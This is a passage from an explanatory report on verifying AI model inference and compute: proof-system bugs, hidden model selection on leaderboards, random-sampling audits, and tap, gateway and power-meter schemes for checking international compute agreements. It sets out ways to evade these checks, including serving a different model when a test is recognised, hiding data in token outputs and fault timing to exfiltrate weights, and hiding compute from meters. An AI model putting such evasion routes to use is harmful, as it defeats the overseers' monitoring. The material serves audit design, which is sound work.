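Sheoran and Wik give several reasons why the mistake recurs. Academic papers usually describe the version with a live verifier and leave programmers to work out what to hash. Large systems have many components, and each team may assume that another has dealt with it. Ordinary tests use honest provers, so they don't reveal the fault. Software that automatically hashes everything the prover sends can help, but programmers still have to add the public inputs themselves.

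### Other faults in proof software

Many of the known faults are in zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), which prove that an ordinary computer program ran correctly. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) tested six zkVMs automatically and found eleven bugs in three of them, including a serious one in a system that auditors had already examined. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, July 2026) reports that an AI auditor found a critical bug in a library for another zkVM, OpenVM. The bug let a dishonest prover get false results accepted in programs that used the library, and version 1.6.0 fixes it.

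On 29 May 2026, a researcher discovered that the proof software behind private transactions in the cryptocurrency Zcash could accept invalid transactions. Developers activated an emergency fix five days later. Torpey (2026), in *Zcash Bug Could Have Let Attackers Print Cryptocurrency Out of Thin Air*, reports that the Zcash Foundation found no evidence of misuse, but that the system's privacy makes this hard for outsiders to confirm. Clients who rely on zero-knowledge proofs of inference could also struggle to tell whether someone had exploited a bug, because a forged proof might look just like a genuine one.

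In September 2026, a payment system called Payy lost about $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) explains that Payy's own equations were correct and that the bug was in the underlying proof system.

A further weakness of zkVMs is that the proof covers only the machine instructions a compiler produces from the programmer's source code. If the compiler translates the code incorrectly, a correct zkVM will produce a valid proof of the wrong computation. Tan and colleagues found that, of 88 known compiler bugs, 48 led to wrong outputs on the zkVM SP1 and 46 on Jolt.

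Existing programs seldom trigger these bugs by accident. The researchers compared the faulty and repaired compilers on 552 combinations of program and bug, and the two produced identical files in 447. In the rest, the code was the same or the outputs agreed on every input tested. However, someone who contributes code to a project can sometimes trigger a bug deliberately, as the researchers did in 11 of 20 projects. Tan and colleagues advise projects to treat the compiler as something they must trust and to track its known bugs. An inference proof also depends on translating a published model into a set of equations, so the client needs some assurance that the translation is correct.

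Automatic tools for finding bugs miss many of them. *SoK* (Kolozyan, Sorger et al., 2026) tested six tools on 70 real bugs in Circom, a language for writing the equations that a proof system checks. At least one tool found 45.7 per cent of the bugs when the researchers isolated the faulty code, but only 19.6 per cent in the complete projects that still compiled. Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof about the software, gives stronger assurance but so far covers only selected parts of most systems. A client of FlashProve could require both its Lean verifier and its faster C++ verifier to accept a proof.

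None of these reports concerns a prover built for language models, but such provers use many of the same techniques and are much newer. Developers can fix most faults in these provers with a software update, which is an advantage over trusted hardware, but proofs that clients accepted before the update remain in doubt. If the update changes how the software generates challenges, the old proofs will no longer pass, and the provider will have to prove the stored responses again.

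## Whether a prover can hide what it leaves out

Even if the proof software has no bugs and a valid proof establishes which weights produced a response, the provider in the example can still choose which 100 proofs to hand over. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents proofs as a way for users to check benchmark results that they would otherwise have to take on trust. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that an auditor can't tell a random sample from a flattering one if the party that holds the data also chooses the sample. In that case, how useful proofs of individual results are depends on how much selection alone can distort the overall results.

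### The best of ten honest scores

A provider that reports only its best score can overstate accuracy a good deal, even when every result is honest. Suppose it tests ten equally good models, and each score equals the true accuracy plus a random error with standard deviation s. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score averages 1.54s above the true accuracy. It falls below the true accuracy only if all ten scores do, which happens about once in a thousand times. On a test with 1,000 questions and a true accuracy of 80 per cent, s is about 1.3 percentage points, so the provider could expect to report about 82 per cent. The average overstatement is 1.16s for the best of five scores and about 2.0s for the best of 27.

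The gain is smaller when the errors in the scores are correlated. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so an easy set of questions raises all their scores. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the average gain from ten versions is 1.54s√(1 − ρ), which is about 1.1s when ρ = 0.5 and 0.5s when ρ = 0.9.

### Hidden versions on leaderboards

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these contests and found that a few large providers could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the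 site. The paper recommends that the site ban providers from withdrawing a score after submission and publish a limit on private versions, for example three at a time.

LMArena, the site's operator, disagrees. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it says that any provider may submit as many public and private versions as the site can test, and that the score differences the researchers cite are within the margin of error. The Decoder reports that LMArena also defends private testing as a legitimate way to find the version users prefer.

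If the versions really differ, choosing the one users prefer gives them a better model. But the published score comes from the same votes that picked the winner, so it includes any luck that helped that version win. The margin of error doesn't rule out this bias, because choosing the highest score favours versions that scored well by chance. Scoring the winner again with new votes would remove the bias while still letting the provider choose which version to offer.

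Arena, as the site is now called, last updated its policy in April 2026. A provider must confirm in writing that the version it tested before release is the one it will release, and if a model isn't public within two weeks of its score, Arena removes it. These rules address the case where a provider tests one model and releases another, but a reader still can't tell from them how many other versions the provider tested and rejected.

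Without that number, outsiders can only ask how many hidden versions it would take to explain a lead. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate this from the size of the lead and an assumed minimum correlation between the hidden versions' scores. They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average on six fixed tests. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different providers, 391 were too small to be statistically significant even if the provider had tested only one version, so sampling error alone makes the order of most of these neighbours doubtful.

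The top-ranked model's lead was one of the three exceptions. It would survive 13 to 17 hidden versions, depending on the assumed correlation. It would survive 27 only if the versions' scores had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for errors in Yang and Chen's estimates. Nobody outside the company can measure this correlation, and it is hard to guess. For one family of small models, it was 0.90 when all questions were pooled, but 0.46 when a short maths test counted as much as a much longer general one. It rose again, to 0.92, when Yang and Chen treated whole subjects, instead of single questions, as randomly sampled. They suggest that leaderboards either ask providers how many candidates they had and how they determined the set, or test the winner on new data.

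### Proved scores and unreported runs

South and colleagues' method lets a provider prove a benchmark score without revealing its model's weights. The provider makes a zero-knowledge proof for each benchmark answer, then publishes the proofs, or one proof that combines them, with the score and a hash of the weights. A client who later doubts an answer can demand a proof that the same weights produced it. In 2024 a single proof for a language model with only 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes, but the newer systems have made the approach much more practical.

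These proofs stop a provider from inventing a score, and the later challenges make it risky to advertise one model's score while serving another. For published research, South and colleagues explain, the public needs to verify only that some model achieves the result on the dataset. That statement is true whether the provider tried one set of weights or tried ten and proved the best. A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that its statement is true, so a faster or more secure proof of the same statement would not reveal the other nine. The same applies to a provider that ran one model on ten datasets and proved the best result. If the ten tries were independent, the proved score is still 1.54 standard errors too high on average.

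The public record is little help in finding the missing runs. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent. No record linked to a preregistration, a plan published before the test that would let readers notice if a result never appeared.

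### Letting a later random value choose

The remedy is to take the choice away from the prover. Karamuk and colleagues designed a protocol for this, called NoCherry. They had private benchmarks in mind, whose owners can't publish the questions without spoiling the test, but it suits the provider's 1,000 responses just as well:

1. The provider hashes each record with its own random salt. It signs a list of the 1,000 hashes, together with the share of records it will reveal (here 10 per cent), a name for the audit and the number of the current beacon round.
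2. It sends the signed list to several servers that independent organisations run. Each server notes the time and accepts the list only if the beacon value that will choose the sample does not exist yet.
3. Two rounds after the one on the list, the beacon emits that value. Anyone can combine it with a hash of the list to calculate which 100 records the provider must open.
4. Each server signs a receipt that contains the list, its time of arrival and the selection.
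5. The provider reveals the 100 records and their salts.
6. The verifier checks the signatures and times, recalculates the selection and compares each record with its hash. It counts any record that the provider fails to open as a failure.

The beacon is drand, a network whose members jointly produce a new value every three seconds. Nobody can predict a value unless a set number of members collude. On a laptop, committing to 100,000 records took 0.2 seconds, and checking a receipt took 0.12 seconds. At 67 bytes per record, the list for 1,000 responses would be about 67 kB.

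The round number on the list stops the provider from obtaining two different selections of records and keeping the one it prefers. Without it, two servers that received the list just before and just after a beacon value appeared would use different values and select different records. This happened in all 60 trials in which Karamuk and colleagues spread the arrivals at three servers over three seconds. With the round number, all 807 submissions that servers accepted used the right round, because a server that receives a list too late has to reject it.

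Opening a record shows what the provider wrote down at the time, which may be false. The provider therefore also has to supply evidence about the computation behind each of the 100 selected responses. With Sable, Solberg's proof system, that would take about 2.6 hours on one GPU and cost $6.40, compared with 26 hours and $64 for all 1,000 responses. Random sampling therefore removes most of the cost that the provider could use to justify choosing the responses itself.

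### The odds of a clean sample

The first record drawn is good with probability 950/1,000. If it is good, the second is good with probability 949/999, and so on down to 851/901 for the hundredth. Multiplying these gives the chance that a random 100 miss all 50 bad responses:

C(950, 100) / C(1,000, 100) ≈ 0.0045,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. The provider would get away with it less than once in 200 audits.

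A random sample of 100 out of 1,000 responses is much less likely to catch rare faults. The probability of missing every bad response is 0.35 when there are ten and 0.90 when there is one. An auditor who finds nothing wrong in the sample can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 29 of the 1,000 responses are bad, but can't justify a smaller bound at that confidence level.

These figures assume a single draw. If the provider can register several lists of the same records, it gets several independent samples and can show the auditor only the one that suits it best. This is like grinding inside one proof, except that the provider retries the whole audit. If the provider has probability P of being caught in one draw, it has probability 1 − P^g of escaping in at least one of g draws.

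| Bad responses among 1,000 | Chance of escape, one draw | Chance of escape, best of five hidden draws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0045 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99999 |

With 50 bad responses, the provider would need about 155 hidden draws for an even chance of escaping detection. Hidden draws also make cheating much harder to deter. For one bad response and a single draw, a penalty of nine times the gain makes cheating unprofitable. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that with five hidden draws, the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

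### One name, one draw

NoCherry prevents repeated draws by allowing only one list per name. A name combines the provider's signing key, a title for the series of audits and a sequence number. The client fixes the name in advance, along with the servers whose receipts it will require. An honest server registers only one list under a given name. So as long as one required server is honest, only one list can collect all the receipts, even if every other server colludes with the provider.

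The provider might also abandon a draw if it dislikes the selection. The beacon value is public, so before the client has seen any receipt, the provider knows which records it has to open. It could then blame a server failure and ask to start again under a new name. This excuse would sometimes be believable, because in 14 of 140 trials with the better of two methods for choosing the round, the list did not reach all three servers in time. This happened only when the researchers delayed some arrivals by 2.5 seconds or more.

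The client therefore asks every required server what it has registered under the old name. If any server holds a list signed by the provider, the client treats that list as the audit, and the provider fails if it can't complete the audit. The client accepts a new name only if every server replies and none holds such a list. Even an honest provider that suffers a real server failure fails the audit instead of getting a second try.

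The protection fails if enough of the beacon's members collude to predict its values. It also needs at least one required server to have an accurate clock, enforce the name rule and list everything it has registered. Even then, a provider could easily create ten signing keys and run the same audit under ten names. Karamuk and colleagues leave this problem to whoever organises the audit. In the deployment they plan, each institution takes part by invitation and has one identity. A regulator could do the same with licensed companies, but this would be difficult with the anonymous resellers behind many shadow APIs.

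An auditor that can count a company's attempts at certification doesn't have to forbid repeated ones. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) considers an AI service that loses its certificate and applies again, perhaps many times. One rule gives the first attempt half of a total error allowance, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. If the allowance is 5 per cent, the chance of ever certifying an unacceptable service stays below 5 per cent, however often the company applies.

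This rule makes it hard for good services to be certified. In a simulation of 24 applications in a row, some from acceptable services and some from services exactly at the limit, 1 per cent of runs included at least one wrongful certification, compared with 23 per cent when every attempt got the full allowance. But the rule certified only 21 per cent of the acceptable services, compared with 94 per cent under the full allowance, because the later tests became almost impossible to pass.

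### Refusing to answer

A provider can also influence which answers a client receives by refusing requests. In Sable, a model's random choices during generation depend on a seed, which combines a random number from the client with the prompt, the settings and the commitment to the weights. The server can calculate the seed as soon as the request arrives. Solberg points out that the server could refuse requests until the client sends a number that produces a seed the provider wants. Each answer the client receives would still have a valid proof.

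Suppose a model recommends the provider's own product in one answer out of five. If the provider refuses whenever the answer would not include that recommendation, and the client retries up to four times, the chance of the recommendation rises to 67 per cent. This does not work at temperature 0, because a retry produces the same answer. Solberg suggests that clients count the refusals for each prompt, or send the random number only after the server has committed to answering.

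Counting every refusal as a failure works well for stored files, which an honest provider should always be able to open. It works less well for proofs. Suppose rounding differences prevent an honest provider from proving ten of its 1,000 responses. By the same arithmetic as before, a random sample of 100 will include at least one of those ten 65 per cent of the time, so a strict auditor would usually fail this provider.

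If the auditor allowed up to three missing proofs, the honest provider would pass about 99 per cent of the time, but a provider with 50 false claims and the same ten rounding failures would pass about 13 per cent of the time. Sampling therefore works best with evidence that an honest provider can almost always produce, such as bit-exact proofs or attestations.

### Audits hidden in ordinary traffic

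If a provider can recognise an auditor's test requests, it can send them to model A and everyone else's requests to model B. The auditor would receive valid proofs for its own requests but learn nothing about which model handled the others.

deVadoss proposes a "sealed" audit of live traffic. Before the audit period starts, the auditor randomly picks which of the coming requests to check and publishes a commitment to their positions. The commitment hides the positions from the provider, which therefore can't treat those requests differently, and binds the auditor to them. An independent judge assesses the selected responses, and the auditor then opens the commitment.

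deVadoss calculates the benefit for a service that may fail at no more than 5 per cent of tasks but really fails at 6 per cent. The auditor checks 400 tasks and certifies the service if it fails at most 11. Suppose the service fails 60 per cent less often when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, its failure rate in the audit is only 2.4 per cent, and it gets its certificate with probability 0.74. If it recognises half of them, the probability is 0.087. In a sealed audit, it is 0.002. These numbers come from assumed failure rates, and deVadoss did not test a real service.

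The method fails if the provider controls the judge or can see which responses the judge is examining while the service is still running. When the method is used to check inference, the provider must also keep the evidence for every response until the auditor opens the commitment, because it doesn't know which ones the auditor has picked. A beacon value drawn at the end of the period would hide the selection just as well, so the auditor's own commitment is mainly useful if the judge needs to start work before the period ends.

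### Treating silence as bad news

An alternative from economics, which needs no beacon or servers, is to assume the worst about whatever a seller does not show. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and sellers can prove their true quality at no cost but can't prove a false one. If every seller stays silent, buyers expect a quality of 50, so sellers above 50 gain by disclosing. Buyers then expect 25 from the sellers who are still silent, so those above 25 disclose too. This continues until only the worst sellers have no reason to disclose, and buyers are right to treat silence as a sign of the lowest quality.

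A client who followed this reasoning would treat the 900 unproved responses as false, so an honest provider would prove them all. But the argument depends on conditions that often don't hold for AI services.

Buyers have to know that the seller could have produced evidence. Suppose half of all sellers have no way to prove their quality. Buyers can no longer assume the worst of a silent seller, so the process stops early. Sellers who could prove their quality stay silent if it is below about 41, and buyers expect a quality of about 41 from any silent seller. Similarly, a provider whose floating-point servers sometimes make a proof impossible can hide false claims among its honest failures.

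Evidence also has to be easy to produce for its absence to be suspicious. Attestations require so little computation that a client could reasonably be suspicious if 900 out of 1,000 were missing, but an honest provider might decline to produce 1,000 full proofs because they require much more.

Readers must be willing to act on their suspicions when a prover leaves something out. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent of reported results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. A reader who took every such gap as a bad sign would have to reject nearly all published results. A regulator is in a stronger position because it can announce in advance that missing evidence counts as failure.

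Finally, readers have to know that something is missing. A client who holds all 1,000 responses knows this, but a visitor to a leaderboard can't know that 26 versions are missing if nobody has mentioned them. NoCherry creates the conditions that the economists assumed, but only for the records on its signed list. The list fixes the number of records, opening one takes almost no effort, and an honest provider must have had every record it committed to.

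### Records that never reach the list

If the provider leaves the 50 bad responses off the list and commits to the other 950, every sample will be clean. More draws or a better beacon would not expose the omission. Karamuk and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the committed records. They compare this with election audits, where a separate check determines whether all the ballots are there.

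*ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap in its own design for supervising American banks. A bank proves how much a lending model's approval rates differ between white and non-white applicants, without revealing the model or the customers' data. A random value from the examiner determines which loan applications are tested. In a trial on real mortgage data, 32 proofs covered 32,768 applications. Each proof took under four seconds to make, and the proved difference was within 0.0029 of the true one.

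The random value selects applications from a pool that the bank supplies, and Uddin and colleagues concede that the bank could filter the pool before the value arrives. They propose that banks commit to the whole pool when they make their regular filings to regulators. These filings have fixed dates, and a bank can't quietly change them afterwards. They haven't built this, and their trial used a fixed extract of the data and a fixed value in place of a random one.

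They also consider an examiner who favours the bank. Taking the random value from a public beacon stops the examiner from inventing it, but the examiner could still wait for a value that gives an easy sample. They would prevent this by publishing the dates of all examinations in advance.

A provider that only has to describe its service's mix of tasks, rather than list its traffic, can still influence what is tested by misreporting that mix. deVadoss simulated providers that could declare any mix, and an auditor who drew the test from the declared mix. For services that should have failed, the chance of being certified rose from 0.2 per cent under honest declarations to 46 per cent. A large enough penalty for differences between the declared and real mixes brought the chance back to about 0.2 per cent, but such a penalty requires someone other than the provider to be able to observe the real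 traffic.

Clients of a commercial service can check for omissions because they have copies of their own responses. Suppose the 1,000 responses had gone to many different clients, and the provider had to publish the root of a Merkle tree of all the responses. A client could then ask for the ten hashes that show its response is in the tree. If the provider left out the 50 bad responses and clients checked one response in ten at random, the chance that nobody would notice would be about 0.5 per cent. Omitting the bad responses would then be about as risky for the provider as including them and hoping that the auditor's sample missed them.

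No client has a copy of the computations a provider does only for itself, including private test runs. An auditor who wants a complete list of them needs a record from outside the provider's software, such as measurements of how much work the provider's machines have done.

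## Whether undeclared computation can be detected

Proofs, reruns and attestations all check work that the prover has declared. A regulator, or a state that has signed an agreement with a rival, may care more about undeclared work. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that rules for the most advanced models increasingly depend on how much computation went into training, but that enforcement relies on developers' own reports.

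### Two sides that expect each other to cheat

Cankaya's 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system for verifying an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China. The prover may be a government working with all its domestic companies, and the verifier may be a similar alliance that wants to steal the prover's weights, code and training data. The two sides might agree to run only approved models and to ban certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a banned purpose.

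Neither side would trust the other's chips. Cankaya argues that nobody can yet prove a complex chip free of hidden faults, and that three decades of research on nuclear inspections produced only very simple chips that both sides could trust. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is therefore not enough on its own.

The verifier's one advantage is that a state that wants to stay in the agreement has to cheat secretly. A single detection can do such a state serious harm, so random checks may be enough to deter it.

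### From the network tap to a verdict

Cankaya's system separates recording the evidence from examining it:

1. Guards and sensors isolate a group of servers, so that data can enter or leave only through cables with network taps, devices that copy passing traffic.
2. Each tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, without interpreting the contents.
3. An optical splitter sends the same signed hashes to both sides. The prover recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
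4. The prover keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest that says which hashes belong to which job.
5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The prover must supply the matching traffic to a sealed facility inside its own data centre.
6. The facility holds at least three computer clusters: the prover's, the verifier's and a third party's. Each checks the traffic against the hashes and reruns the computation.
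7. The clusters check the job against the agreed rules. A verdict leaves the facility only if they all agree.

The prover can't forge a pass, because the verifier's own cluster has to agree. The prover also sees everything that leaves, so the verifier can't take secrets out unnoticed. Either side could block a verdict by making its cluster disagree, but that would trigger an investigation. The clusters can use ordinary GPUs for the reruns. A simpler, trusted computer gives the GPU the inputs but withholds the claimed output, so the GPU can't copy it.

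A prover that can't produce the traffic behind a hash fails immediately. A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, since the cause could be cheating or a technical fault. The two sides would need to measure the usual rate of faults and agree in advance how to investigate mismatches.

Taps would help catch the provider that omits its 50 bad responses from the list. If all 1,000 responses left through tapped cables, the verifier could sample from all of them, and reruns would expose model B. If the provider served the 50 from a server outside the monitored group, it couldn't show those clients their responses in the taps' record.

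### How much can leave unnoticed

A tap can't detect hidden computation inside the servers. It can only make the results difficult to send out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, design a gateway for this purpose and estimate what could still get past it.

Network packets have fields that the sender can fill freely, such as port numbers, and a prover could use these to send a message. The gateway overwrites these fields with random values. To prevent either side from choosing the values, each commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the gateway uses a combination of the two. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing reveals very little.

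The model's output is the largest remaining channel. If reruns tolerate small rounding differences, a prover could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Statistical checks can limit this capacity but can't eliminate it, as Cankaya notes, so the design needs bit-exact reruns.

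Random checks have to be frequent as well as exact. A token can carry up to about 17 bits, so even 0.1 per cent of this cluster's tokens could carry the same model out in about two weeks. Detecting a rate that low takes roughly 3,000 checks, and the verifier would have to complete them well before then.

A prover could also send a message through the timing of faked hardware failures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this channel could carry about one kilobit a day, which is far too little for a model's weights but enough for 125 characters of text. The system is therefore better at stopping a prover from secretly training a model and sending out its weights than at stopping hidden work whose useful result is a short answer. Limiting that work requires some measure of what the machines are doing.

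### Which parts exist

Most parts of the system have a working relative, but nobody has yet built and tested the whole.

| Part | What it prevents | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Results leaving without a record | Commercial taps, which stock exchanges and telecoms companies use |
| Gateway that rewrites packet fields and timing | Messages hidden in the form of the traffic | A research device for 100-gigabit links and a slow software simulation |
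| Optical splitters and one-way links | The verifier's equipment leaking the prover's secrets | Standard components, untested in this combination |
| Sealed facility | The verifier reading the traffic, or the prover forging a verdict | Similar devices for inspecting nuclear warheads |
| Bit-exact reruns | Messages hidden in model output | A slow emulator, tested on a 4-billion-parameter model |
| Enclosures, filters and jamming | Signals sent by radio or through power cables | Specialised security equipment that is hard to mass-produce |
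| Memory challenges (optional) | Spare memory that undeclared work could use | Early tests of wiping memory |

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. Explaining all of a data centre's ordinary traffic may be harder. The taps also record administrators' sessions, file transfers and other customers' data, and Cankaya and colleagues don't settle how much of this a rerun could reproduce. The prover could use any traffic that can't be reproduced to hide undeclared computation.

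*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar system that records encrypted traffic. The prover must show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output well. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the output can contain. This design also has no prototype yet.

Even a finished system would require trust in people. Inspectors would have to confirm that no cable bypasses a tap, and guards would have to stop anyone from changing the wiring afterwards. Each side would also have to trust its own small computers, and both would have to accept the splitters, which are simple enough to inspect under a microscope.

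### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power supply might reveal hidden work without relying on the prover's software. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate how much work a prover could hide from such a meter. They assume that nobody can falsify the reading and that the declared work really ran.

The main difficulty is that the energy per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100 GPU it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Even within a 16-bit format it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some values take more energy to multiply than others. The verifier has to allow for the most energy that honest computation could use, so a prover whose declared work uses less can use the difference for undeclared computation.

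Let β be the largest hidden workload that the meter can't rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do if it ran declared work at full speed. Then

β = min{[h(r₁ − r₀) + o] / r_c, (1 − h)γ}.

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and r_c is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The symbol o is the uncertainty about the machine's background power, expressed per operation at full speed. Hidden work may use a faster number format, and γ is the ratio of the two speeds. The first limit comes from the energy available for hidden work, and the second comes from the time available.

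For declared work in 16-bit numbers and hidden work in 8-bit numbers, r₁ − r₀ is 1.09, o is 0.132 and r_c is 0.51, all in picojoules, and γ is 2. The worst case for the verifier is h = 0.42, where the energy limit is (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.132) / 0.51, or about 1.16, and the time limit is 0.58 × 2, also about 1.16. Metering therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because 8-bit operations run twice as fast.

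This is an upper bound that real schedules may not reach. In a test on an A100, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity without using more energy than an honest run might. The most work that can be hidden from a verifier with only a meter and the declared format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 of capacity.

Further information lowers the upper bound. Each row below also assumes everything in the rows above it.

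| What the verifier also knows | Upper bound on hidden work (β) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The declared number format | 1.16 | The verifier must confirm the format |
| The energy the declared work needs, from rerunning it | 0.34 | Requires knowing the prover's clock speed |
| That hidden work resembles one of two measured language-model workloads | 0.071 | Other useful work may need less energy |
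| That the chip was warm throughout | 0.059 | Relies on all the conditions above |

No verifier can yet reliably observe the clock speed from outside. Without knowing the clock speed, rerunning the declared work reduces β only to about 1. The bound of 0.34 also assumes that the prover's and verifier's hardware differ in energy use by no more than 0.05 picojoules per operation. The measurements came from the built-in energy counter on one GPU model. Kimpson and colleagues don't extend the bound to a whole data centre, where the prover could also choose how to divide work among the machines.

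Even if the bound of 0.059 applied to 100,000 GPUs, as much undeclared work as 5,900 of them could do might still go undetected. A meter would not help against the provider in the example, because model B uses less energy than model A and only an unusually high total is suspicious.

### Why a meter can't confirm the declared work

Two different jobs can use the same amount of energy, so if the prover runs another job in place of the declared one, the meter may still show what the verifier expects. The bound then no longer applies, because the hidden job can also use the time and energy that the prover attributed to the declared one.

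When the machine is fully busy, h is 1 and the formula gives β = 0, because the declared work leaves no time for anything else. But this conclusion is correct only if the machine did the declared work and that work needed as much computation as the prover said.

A proof or a rerun can establish that the declared output follows from the input, but not that this machine produced it during the period in question or that the method used all the declared computation. The hollow models of Gong and colleagues can satisfy an inference proof with much less computation than their declared size implies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats exaggerated claims of computing use as a particular threat when a verifier combines partial reruns with power measurements. The verifier therefore needs to establish how much computation the job requires, as well as whether its answer is correct.

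### Making hidden training impractical

A verifier worried mainly about training could restrict communication between machines instead of accounting for every operation, because large-scale training usually needs GPUs to exchange far more data than inference does. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* finds support for this in public evidence and simple experiments, but warns that new training methods could reduce this traffic. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* judges that governments could securely limit bandwidth to 100 kilobits a second with a year's preparation.

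*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking whether a data centre's work divides into separate jobs with limited inputs, outputs and computation. It argues that inference naturally divides this way and that training a frontier model cannot. The check would not require developers to reveal confidential information, but it would not detect an approved model answering banned questions, because that is ordinary inference.

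### Layers with a common weakness

Since every mechanism has gaps, some designs combine several. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, do this for a network of paid inference servers:

- A TEE signs hashes of the query and the response, and the client provisionally accepts the answer in about half a second.
- Other members of the network can rerun the model and dispute the answer before a deadline.
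- The network occasionally selects an answer at random, and the server must prove it cryptographically.

A server that loses a dispute or fails a proof forfeits its deposit. The layers protect against different failures. Someone who steals a TEE's signing key can attest to a false answer, but the key doesn't help that answer pass a rerun or a proof check.

If the hardware fails, nearly all the protection comes from the challengers. Chan and colleagues give the chance of detection as

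1 − (1 − ρ)(1 − P),

where ρ is the chance of a random proof and P is the chance that a challenger notices. With ρ at 1 per cent and P at 90 per cent, the server gets caught 90.1 per cent of the time. With no challengers, the figure is 1 per cent, and the penalty would have to exceed 99 times the gain to deter cheating. The published algorithm is weaker still. It selects 1 per cent of batches and then checks one answer in each, so in a batch of 100 any given answer has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection. A network could correct this by drawing answers individually.

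Challengers may also be unable to rerun a query because they can't see it. Clients encrypt their queries so that only the TEE can read them, and the server publishes only a hash of the query with the response. Chan and colleagues don't explain how a challenger would obtain the query. A client could reveal it, but would lose privacy and would first need a reason to be suspicious.

The results come from simulations, and the stated cost of $0.07 per query excludes the cost of the random proofs. Chan and colleagues put the cost of verifying one proof at $45, so checking 1 per cent of queries would add an average of $0.45 per query.

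*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, which combines hash commitments with a trusted execution environment (TEE). The provider runs the model on ordinary hardware and commits to the values that pass between blocks of layers. The client later picks a block, and a TEE recomputes it. If the TEE fails, the client can still use the hashes to detect later changes to the record, but can't detect a record that was false from the start.

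Both designs begin with an output or record that the prover has supplied. If the prover runs a job privately and commits to nothing, there is no response to dispute or block to recompute, so adding more proofs or challengers wouldn't help detect the job.

Taps and power meters can fill part of this gap because they collect evidence even when the prover declares nothing. They also fail in different ways, since a secret cable could bypass a tap but the hidden work would still use electricity. However, the same inspectors and guards may protect both. Suppose taps miss 20 per cent of violations and meters miss 50 per cent. If these failures are independent, both miss a violation 10 per cent of the time. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the prover has corrupted the guards and disabled both, the figure rises to 19 per cent. More equipment under the same guards could not reduce it below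 10 per cent, so a verifier might gain more from a second, independent team of inspectors.

All these layers also depend on a complete list of data centres. An undeclared site has no taps, meters or inspectors, and the design by Cankaya and colleagues does not cover finding such sites. The verifier would need other evidence, such as records of chip sales or signs of large electricity use where the prover has declared no data centre.
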